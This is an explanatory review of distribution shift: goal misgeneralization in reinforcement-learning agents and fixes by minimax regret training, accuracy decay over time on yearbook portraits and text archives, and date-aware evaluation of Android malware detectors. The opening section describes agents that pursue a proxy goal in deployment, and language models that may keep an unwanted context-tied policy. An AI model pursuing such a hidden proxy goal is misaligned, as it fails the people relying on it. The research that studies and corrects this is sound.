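Scoring the same attempts twice, once for the true goal and once for the proxy, gives a cleaner measurement. A low true score with a high proxy score indicates a wrong goal, and two low scores indicate lost skill. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used scores like these in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to check that their agents had kept their skills.

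This requires a good guess at the proxy, and several guesses may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been going right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent walked through and kept going right, which supports "go right".

The same experiment showed an inconsistency between the two outputs of the agent's network, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and in a separate test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inspected only the critic would conclude that the agent was heading for the wall, and would wrongly predict its behaviour once the wall became permeable.

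Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that doesn't rely on a single guess. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One is that an agent pursued some goal from a list, and the other is that a "device" followed a fixed rule from observations to actions. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand,

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

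where p_agent averages over the possible goals and p_device over the possible rules. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its return is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of behaviour. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths to the correct position. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is feasible here because the possible goals are mostly the squares of the grid. The researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to decide which goals to include.

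### Why ordinary training tolerates the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how training is affected by α, the share of training levels that are "distinguishing". A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the maze, distinguishing levels are mostly those with the cheese away from the corner.

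Standard training maximises the average return over P. Suppose the best possible return is 1 on every level, and 1% of the training levels have cheese somewhere other than the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average return of at least 0.99. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at this policy. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this example. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true return, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment.

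The theorem proves that the failure is possible, but not that training will produce it. A short calculation also limits how bad it can be when α is larger than ε. The average shortfall in training is

α × (shortfall on distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) × (shortfall on other levels) ≤ ε

so the shortfall on distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With ε = 0.01, the agent could lose everything on those levels if α is 1%, at most half of the return if α is 2%, and at most a tenth if α is 10%. This assumes that the distinguishing levels in deployment resemble those in training. If deployment contains only such levels, 1/α is also their importance weight.

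### Training on the levels with the most regret

The alternative is to train for the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. In minimax regret training, a second procedure, called the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more levels of the second kind.

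Selecting the levels with the lowest return, rather than the highest regret, would not work as well, because some mazes have no route to the cheese. The agent's return in those mazes is always zero, so the adversary could fill the training set with them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret leaves them out.

The second theorem states that, whatever the value of α, any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return under every deployment distribution over the same levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

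The full guarantee requires an adversary that can find the worst levels, a space of levels that includes the distinguishing ones, and a reward that is correct on those distinguishing levels. An imperfect adversary weakens the bound only in proportion to its error. If the agent cannot see the whole level, zero regret may be unattainable and the bound is looser.

### The share at which each method fails

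Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games:

- In *Cheese in the corner*, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary training levels and elsewhere in distinguishing ones.
- In *Cheese on a dish*, the cheese and a dish are together in ordinary levels and apart in distinguishing ones.
- In *Keys and chests*, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only chests give a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

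They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Some test levels have no solution, so even a perfect agent cannot get the full return. They therefore also trained agents only on distinguishing levels, to use as reference models.

The standard method was domain randomization, which samples training levels from P. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, so one useful level can lead to many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

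Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level so far. The researchers also tried an exact value from an algorithm that solves the level, which would rarely be available outside a simple game.

| Game | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Fails below about 10% | All succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
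| Cheese on a dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeed at some shares where domain randomization fails |
| Keys and chests | Fails below about 10% | ACCEL succeeds at every share above zero with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least reliable regret-based method overall. Regret is hard to estimate in keys and chests because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests. If the agent's best attempt at a level was poor, the estimated regret is low, so the adversary skips the levels that the agent needs.

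The thresholds in the table are approximate, and the change from failure to success is gradual. The researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze layout, and the agent found it in more of them as α rose or the method became more advanced. Longer training also made domain randomization slightly more robust in *Cheese on a dish*. The ε/α limit would suggest this, because longer training should reduce ε.

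Domain randomization needed about five times as large a share in two of these three games, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. The required share probably depends on how easy the proxy is to learn, how close training comes to the optimum, and how much return the agent loses by following the proxy.

### Beyond games with known goals

In all these games, the researchers knew the true goal and had a plausible proxy in mind before they tested the agents. Minimax regret training has the considerable advantage that it can be used without knowing the proxy, but it requires levels where the proxy fails. If α is zero and the edits cannot create such levels, the adversary cannot find any. ACCEL succeeded at α = 0 when the researchers allowed edits that could create them, such as moving the cheese in a maze. A developer of a household robot would have to build a simulator that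 varies the relevant feature without knowing which feature that is.

The reward also has to be right in rare situations, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. Sometimes the designers have not decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which could not be determined from the training levels. An adversary could not determine whether it was a failure either until someone assigned a reward to the gem.

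The agent could also keep learning after deployment. The *CoinRun* paper reports that an agent using a method called ACE to learn from the test levels, without reward information from them, generalised to the correct goal. This resembles using unlabelled inputs from Q in image classification, and it too must depend on an assumption, here about which of the possible goals is correct.

Language models add a further difficulty because one model can behave differently in different contexts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a mechanism in which a model approximates a mixture of policies, each tied to some condition. Training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. If so, a few disambiguating examples could correct the model's behaviour in similar contexts but leave the unwanted policy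 intact elsewhere. The paper uses deliberately artificial constructions to show that the problem can occur, so it cannot establish how common the problem is in ordinary language models. To produce a direct counterpart to the CoinRun curve, researchers would vary the share of disambiguating examples in a language model's training data and then test the model in contexts that those examples did not cover.

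## Yearbook portraits and other dated data: how performance falls with lag

Moving the coin in CoinRun replaced one distribution with another in a single step. With dated archives, researchers can instead choose any training cutoff and measure a model's performance on data from one, ten or fifty years later.

Yearbook is a standard archive for this purpose. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits from American high school yearbooks, dated 1905 to 2013, so that historians could study them by computer. Machine-learning researchers use the portraits for the simple task of classifying students as male or female. The pose stays much the same over the century, but hairstyles, clothes and image quality change. When boys start to grow their hair long, long hair becomes weaker evidence that a portrait shows a girl, so the data can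 undergo concept shift as well as covariate shift.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six tasks with dated data, including Yearbook. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tested it on portraits from 1971 to 2013. It was right for 98.0% of held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5% of the later ones, a fall of 18.5 points. The average fall across the six tasks was 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score (the abstract gives 20%). They also tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training, including methods for continual learning and for robustness across groups, and none was consistently better. *Wild-Time* has since been used to test new methods. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, reports that reweighting the training examples improved accuracy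 on the later portraits for most of the benchmark's methods.

Yao and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs for each dataset and kept the one with the largest fall, so the 18.5 points are not a typical fall for Yearbook. Accuracy also didn't decline steadily after 1970. The models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Researchers need results for many cutoffs to separate the effect of lag from that of a particular cutoff.

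### The drift matrix

In its second test, *Wild-Time* trains a model on data up to each date in turn and scores it on the next few periods. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) extend this to every pair of periods. In their drift matrix, M_ij is the score on period j of a model trained on data through period i. They hold back 30% of each period's data from training to test the model on periods up to and including i.

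Here is an invented matrix with three periods, in percent:

| Training cutoff | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of period 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| End of period 2 | 90 | 92 | 84 |
| End of period 3 | 89 | 91 | 94 |

Holzinger and Colletti summarise a matrix with three numbers:

- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where the model is tested on the last period of its training data. Here it is (90 + 92 + 94)/3 = 92%.
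- The future score is the average of all cells with j > i, where the test period comes after the cutoff. Here it is (80 + 70 + 84)/3 = 78%.
- Decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score, here 14 points. For measures of error, where lower is better, the subtraction goes the other way.

They also average the cells at each lag to draw a "forgetting curve." In the example, accuracy is 92% at a lag of zero, 82% at one period and 70% at two.

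Decay can be positive even if the data never change. Suppose the three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in every period because each has more training data than the one before. The in-distribution score is 80% and the future score is (70 + 70 + 80)/3 = 73.3%, so decay is 6.7 points. Two of the three scores in the future average come from the first model and none from the last, which gives more weight to the models with less training data.

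### Twenty-one models on Yearbook

Holzinger and Colletti divided Yearbook into single years and kept the 104 years with enough portraits. They trained four families of network from scratch, each in three sizes:

- Multilayer perceptrons treat the image as a list of numbers and have no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours.
- Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image, so they can detect the same local pattern anywhere.
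- Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train.
- Vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn which patches to combine.

They also used nine pre-trained vision encoders, keeping the encoders' weights frozen (unchanged) and training only a final linear layer on the portraits. All results are averages over five training runs. This table shows eight of the 21 models.

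| Model | In-distribution score | Future score | Decay (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Medium convolutional network | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Small convolutional network | 87.0% | 74.7% | 12.3 | 33% |
| Medium perceptron | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| Small perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
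| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16 (frozen) | 72.2% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The in-distribution scores here are the published future scores plus the published decay. Holzinger and Colletti call 62.3% the small perceptron's starting accuracy in one place, but their results table lists it as the future score. Elsewhere they give the perceptron's in-distribution score as about 69.3%, which matches the table apart from rounding.

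The convolutional networks had the highest in-distribution scores and some of the largest decay, and the frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design. In their account, convolutional filters help a network find the local details that best separate boys from girls in a given period, and those details are the first to stop working when fashions change.

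As evidence, Holzinger and Colletti mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. When they moved the cutoff from 1950 to 1970, the large convolutional network's sensitivity narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while the large perceptron's stayed spread across the whole frame. The maps show a difference in what the networks use, but they don't show that the appearance of eyes changed more over the years than other cues did. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive.

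### Other explanations for the decay

Convolution doesn't seem to cause the extra decay, because the medium and large convolutional networks lose only 1.2 and 1.5 points more than perceptrons of the same size. The medium perceptron also loses slightly more than the small convolutional network. The gap is 5.2 points between the small models, which have just under 100,000 parameters each, but this is probably because the small perceptron learned so little in the first place.

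A model with low initial accuracy has fewer points to lose, so the drops are easier to compare as shares of each model's initial accuracy above chance, which is about 50% on this task. The small perceptron started 19.4 points above chance and lost 7.1 of them, or 37%. The large convolutional network started 42.7 points above chance and lost 32% of that margin. By this measure the frozen encoders are mostly the least robust group, with losses from 31% for ConvNeXt-S to 50% for DINOv3-S.

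The scores also fit the pattern Miller and colleagues found for ImageNet models. A straight line through the 21 pairs of in-distribution and future scores has an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 0.77, so a model with one more point of in-distribution accuracy has about 0.77 more points of future accuracy. No model is more than 1.7 points from the line, and the medium and large convolutional networks are within 0.2 points of it. Because the slope is below 1, decay grows with in-distribution accuracy whatever the architecture. In-distribution accuracy predicts the future score very well on Yearbook, although Holzinger and Colletti conclude that it does not predict temporal robustness. The large convolutional network has the highest future score of all 21 models, so it would still be the best choice for use over the coming decades.

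Some of the measured decay must also come from a shortage of early training data. Yearbook has only about 730 portraits from before 1930, going by the counts from Yao and colleagues. Models with the 20 earliest cutoffs trained on a few hundred portraits at most. Those with the 1905 cutoff, for example, averaged between 45% and 50% on later years in all five groups, no better than guessing. If the 104 years include every year from 1930 on, the 20 earliest cutoffs account for 19% of the cells in the in-distribution score but 35% of those in the future score. The shortage should inflate the measured decay most for networks that improve a lot with more data.

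The same problem affects the far end of the forgetting curves, where all the models approach chance. A lag of 90 years is possible only with a cutoff before 1924, so the longest lags come from the models with the least training data. The curves therefore can't show how much of the decline is due to lag and how much to limited training data.

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) controlled for training set size. They compared models trained on the last four periods with models trained on the full history, then repeated the comparison using a random subset of the full history that was the same size as the recent sample. A drift matrix with training sets of equal size at every cutoff would likewise show how much accuracy falls with lag alone.

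Results for single cutoffs avoid the uneven weighting, and they don't fit the inductive-bias explanation well. The table gives the average decay in points. A negative number means the models did better on later years than on the cutoff year.

| Group | Cutoff 1944 | Cutoff 1978 | Cutoff 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 16.7 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Residual networks | 16.2 | −1.4 | −7.1 |
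| Perceptrons | 12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |
| Vision transformers | 20.3 | −5.9 | −8.4 |
| Frozen encoders | 21.4 | −4.4 | −6.1 |

With a 1944 cutoff, the frozen encoders lost more accuracy than the convolutional networks, even though they had started lower. With a 1978 cutoff, 18 of the 21 models were more accurate on later portraits than on held-out portraits from 1978. The 1978 portraits seem to have been unusually hard. The large convolutional network scored 85.9% on them, compared with 97.1% on the 1944 portraits with the earlier cutoff. The results for the 2012 cutoff are weaker evidence because 2013 is the only later year.

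Pre-training may still be useful on old portraits, despite the frozen encoders' low scores. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), plain training with two larger DINOv2 models gave error rates of 13.8% and 12.5% on future periods of Yearbook. The frozen DINOv2-S had an average error of 37.3% in the drift matrix. The two studies used different protocols, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of model size or freezing, but it shows how much the result depends on the set-up.

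### Product reviews and research papers

Holzinger and Colletti repeated the experiment on two collections of text. The first is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into 20 six-month periods. The model predicts a review's rating, from one to five stars. Most ratings are high, so they calculated the mean squared error separately for each star rating and averaged the five results.

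The second collection consists of the titles and abstracts of arXiv preprints from 2000 to 2025, grouped by year. The model predicts which of seven subject categories a paper belongs to, and the score is the AUC averaged over the categories.

The periods contained too few examples to train a text encoder from scratch, so four families of models used word representations from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model whose weights stayed frozen. Another group consisted of frozen language encoders with only a small output layer to train.

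On Amazon reviews, recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, had an error of 0.68 to 0.71 in distribution, and their error rose by 0.106 to 0.128 on later reviews. Feed-forward networks that ignore word order started at about 0.76, and their error rose by 0.075 to 0.089. This resembles the Yearbook result, in that the models with lower initial error got worse by more, but the transformers weaken the pattern. The small transformer had an initial error of 0.686, almost as low as the best recurrent network's, and its error rose by 0.090.

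Holzinger and Colletti also write that the ranking eventually inverts, so that the models with the closest fit end up among the least accurate. That happened at the earliest cutoff. Recurrent networks trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014 had an average error of 1.101 on later reviews, compared with 0.993 for the feed-forward networks. With a cutoff three years later, the recurrent networks were ahead again, with an error of 0.794 compared with 0.817. In the future scores for the whole matrix, all three recurrent networks are more accurate than all three feed-forward ones.

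On arXiv papers, the architecture made almost no difference. The four families averaged similar AUCs in distribution, mostly between 97% and 98%, and every model lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's representations already contain most of the information about a paper's topic, so no architecture can gain much by extracting more.

The frozen encoders ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 did worse, losing 7.3 and 6.5 points. They also had the lowest in-distribution scores, about 92%, whereas on Yearbook the weaker models lost fewer points. DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on Amazon reviews, with a loss of only 0.043, so its robustness depends on the task. The text results are averages of only three training runs per model, and Holzinger and Colletti advise against relying on small differences in rank.

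### Harder data or an outdated model

A reference model can show how much of the fall in performance comes from harder data. Yao and colleagues approximated such a model by adding later data to the training set.

| Task | In-distribution score | Later data, trained on earlier periods | Later data, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
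| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Category of arXiv papers, from titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The paper concludes that performance did not fall because the later data were harder. The table supports this for five of the tasks, where training on later data restored most of the lost performance. The exception is readmission, where adding later data made the predictions slightly worse.

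The Yearbook figure of 94.6% also needs some caution, because memorisation may have raised it. The test set contains every portrait from 1971 to 2013, and the merged training set appears to include many of them. Even with this possible advantage, accuracy in the worst year was only 78.6%, so some years may really be harder.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that harder data explain much more of the fall. They start from the ratio

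g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy on data from time τ of a model trained on data from time t. The denominator is the accuracy of a reference model, which uses the same method but trains on data from time τ. If the older model does better than the reference model, they set the ratio to 1.

They build three metrics on these accuracies, and the invented matrix above can illustrate them:

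- The Temporal Adaptation Score is the older model's average accuracy over the next few periods divided by the reference models' average accuracy. For the first cutoff it is (80 + 70)/(92 + 94) = 0.81.
- The Stability Horizon is the greatest lag at which g is still at or above a chosen threshold. For the first cutoff, g is 80/92 = 0.87 after one period and 70/94 = 0.74 after two. With a threshold of 0.8, the horizon is one period.
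- The Drift Horizon is the lag at which accumulated changes in accuracy exceed a limit. A running total starts at zero, and each period adds the absolute difference from the accuracy at the cutoff, minus a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, the total is 8 after one period and 26 after two. If the limit is 15, the horizon is two periods.

In their main example, which uses Yearbook portraits from around 1970, one method scored 99% on portraits from the training period and about 77% on later ones. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was close to 90%, so the reference models must have averaged about 86% on the later portraits. On these figures, better training data would have recovered about 9 of the 22 lost points, and the other 13 come from harder portraits. Holzinger and Colletti's results for 1978 also suggest that portraits from that decade were hard. But their large convolutional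 network reached 98.2% on portraits from 2013 after training on everything up to 2012, so the task did not keep getting harder.

The size of the effect depends on how good the reference model is. Iovine and colleagues trained their ordinary model separately on each year, and Yearbook has only about 500 portraits a year from the late 1970s. A reference model trained on so little data may do badly even if the portraits are no harder than before, which would raise the older model's Temporal Adaptation Score.

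Dividing one accuracy by another also makes weak models look better than they are when guessing is often right. The method in the 1970 example kept 90% of its accuracy, but only about 76% (27 of 36 points) of its lead over the 50% that guessing gives. A coin flip would have a Temporal Adaptation Score of about 1 on Yearbook, because its accuracy is 50% on both past and future data. The metric helps explain why accuracy fell, but a model with a high value isn't necessarily a good choice.

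Averaged over all cutoffs, the seven methods that Iovine and colleagues tested on Yearbook had Temporal Adaptation Scores between 96.2% and 97.8%. Ordinary training scored 94.7% in distribution and 91.8% on later portraits, a fall of 2.9 points. They used *Wild-Time*'s code, in which the streaming test covers the ten years after each cutoff, whereas the 18.5-point fall comes from a single cutoff and portraits up to 43 years later. With the same archive and training method, the fall can vary by a factor of six depending on the cutoff and lag.

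On *Wild-Time*'s satellite images, simple fine-tuning and MoCo, a contrastive learning method, had almost the same in-distribution accuracy (32.5% and 32.8%), but fine-tuning was more accurate on later images (27.1% against 21.3%). Fine-tuning also had a higher Temporal Adaptation Score (75.9% against 63.4%), though the accuracies alone are enough to tell which method lasted better. Synaptic Intelligence had the highest Temporal Adaptation Score, 80.1%, but was slightly less accurate on later images than fine-tuning.

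Fine-tuning had an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years with a threshold of 0.6, which accepts a loss of 40% relative to the reference model. Its average Drift Horizon was 6.4 years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as significant drift after about six years. But the test covered only six years after each cutoff, and they recorded a 7 whenever the total stayed below the limit, as it did for eight of the ten cutoffs. The other two crossed the limit after two and six years, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test. The Drift Horizon also doesn't use the reference model and counts improvements as drift, so it can't distinguish an outdated model from harder or easier data.

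## Android malware detectors: how the choice of dates changes the score

Researchers have often tested malware detectors on data shuffled without regard to date, so a detector trains on some apps that are newer than the ones it is tested on. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how this affects the scores of Android detectors. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 on shuffled data, but 0.58 when it trained on one year of apps and then classified those from the next two years.

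These scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### How a random split lets in the future

The usual random split is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the data and divide them into ten parts, then train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set.

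Malware authors often release many variants of one program, together called a family. Suppose the data contain three variants of a family that first appeared in June 2016. If shuffling puts one of them in the test set, there is only about a 1% chance that both of the others are there too, so the detector has almost certainly trained on a close relative. A detector deployed in May 2016 would have trained on none. Shuffling draws the training and test apps from the same mixture of years, so their overlap is close to 1, but in deployment new families keep appearing that are outside the support of the training data.

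A cross-validation score therefore estimates in-distribution performance, which is how well the detector would do if apps stopped changing. It misleads only when people read it as a forecast of how the detector will do on future apps.

### Three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app. Cross-validation breaks this rule, and so do the ten random splits in the original Drebin paper.
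2. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same window of time. If the harmless apps are all newer, a detector can learn to recognise Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in deployment. Estimates for Android range from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

The third rule matters because precision depends on the proportion of malware in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it makes 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector makes 720 correct detections and 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89.

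One published result breaks all three rules. *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. Its best F1, 0.99, comes from cross-validation on malware from June 2013 to March 2014 and harmless apps from March 2016. About 85% of these apps were malware, so flagging every app would have scored 0.92. MaMaDroid scored 0.92 on a set that combined the same harmless apps with malware from January to May 2016. About half of that set was malware, so flagging every app would have scored 0.67.

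### The scores under each split

The original experiment used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, taken from the public archive AndroZoo, and 10% of them were malware. An app counted as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. A later version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin, such as the permissions an app requests. In both versions, the realistic test uses apps from 2014 for training and apps from all later years for testing.

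| Split (10% malware throughout) | Drebin, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | Drebin, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different windows | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

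Pendlebury and colleagues describe the fall in scores as up to 50%. MaMaDroid's score falls the most, by 51 points, or 61% of its original value. Some of the fall may come from having less training data, because the 2014 training data contain about 58,000 apps, while cross-validation trains on about 117,000.

Breaking a rule doesn't always raise the score. In the extended experiment, Drebin scored 0.30 with mismatched windows, lower than its 0.47 in the realistic setup. A detector that has learned to tell old apps from new ones may do badly when that difference changes in the test. DeepDrebin's reported score of 0.36 in the realistic setup looks too low, since the error counts Kan and colleagues report elsewhere imply about 0.45.

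An unrealistic malware share can completely hide the effect of time. When Pendlebury and colleagues used datasets that were 90% malware and tested only on apps newer than the training apps, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, about the same as the 0.95 a detector would get by flagging every app.

### Area under time

A single F1 for the whole test period doesn't show when the detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute a score for each month and summarise the curve as the area under time (AUT). With N monthly scores f₁ to f_N,

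AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. This is the trapezoid rule, and it amounts to an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

Suppose a detector's F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at some point in a four-month test:

| Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57 |
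| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3 = 0.83 |

F1 falls by 0.4 in both rows, and only the start of the fall differs. A low AUT can therefore result from a large fall, an early fall, or a detector that was never good. A constant F1 of 0.57 gives the same AUT as the first row, and so do the first row's scores in reverse order. Pendlebury and colleagues planned to add the slope of the curve to distinguish detectors with similar AUTs.

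The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. In the original experiment, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, and it seemed the most robust. Over 48 months in the extended experiment, it scored 0.49 and Drebin 0.50. The averages for each year show why:

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
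| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin was ahead only in the second year. Kan and colleagues accordingly withdrew the earlier claim that the neural network was more robust.

They also tested a detector for Windows programs, which had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files, which had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though ten weeks may be too short to show much drift.

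### What new labels and abstaining recovered

Pendlebury and colleagues compared three ways to slow the decline. Full retraining adds every app from the past month, with its label, to the training set. Active learning labels only the apps the detector classifies with the least confidence. Abstaining, which they call rejection, sends apps with uncertain classifications to quarantine for a person to inspect. The third column is based on an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand.

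| Method | Apps to label or inspect over 24 months | Days of work | Drebin AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Active learning, 5% a month | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Full retraining | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Abstaining | 10,283 for Drebin, 3,595 for MaMaDroid | 129 and 45 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

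The first few labels produced the largest gain per label. For Drebin, labelling 1% of the apps (709 labels) recovered just over half as much performance as full retraining, which would have taken more working days than the two years contain. Abstaining gave Drebin about the same score as labelling 1% but left more than 10,000 apps to inspect, and it slightly lowered MaMaDroid's score. In the extended experiment, labelling 1% of apps for 48 months required 1,993 labels and raised Drebin's score from 0.50 to 0.63 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.65. Full retraining raised them to 0.79 and 0.82.

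Even with monthly retraining on every label, Drebin's AUT in the original experiment stayed below its cross-validation score of 0.91. Monthly retraining can't help the detector recognize a new malware family in the month it first appears.

The gains may also be overstated, because the labels were assigned in hindsight. Antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle, and the researchers chose their end date so that the verdicts would be stable. A company that retrained every month would have to use less reliable labels or pay for its own analysis.

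One improvement needed no new labels. Discarding harmless apps until malware made up half of the training set raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. Its recall tripled, from 0.20 to 0.60, but its false alarms over two years rose from 274 to 4,160. MaMaDroid's developers had trained it on sets with about half malware or more, so part of the gap between their results and the 0.32 probably comes from the training mix instead of the dates. (A later section covers updating schedules outside security.)

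### Whether to test on older malware

In reply to *TESSERACT*, Onwuzurike and colleagues argue that a robust detector should detect past, present and future malware. Old malware stays in circulation, they argue, so a detector that could no longer detect it would be open to attacks that others had already solved. They add that analysts sometimes discover that an app accepted years ago was malicious, and that new malware can be based on such missed families. They had tested MaMaDroid on apps both older and newer than its training data. On apps up to four years older, its F1 was between 0.93 and 0.97. On newer malware, it was 0.86 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.51 after four.

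Pendlebury and colleagues argue that a detector should be expected to score well on old malware, because training on one variant of an old family makes related variants easy to detect. The high score is therefore misleading as evidence that the detector will keep working over time. MaMaDroid's results support this: its scores on older apps hardly changed as the gap between training and test dates grew, while its scores on newer apps fell steadily.

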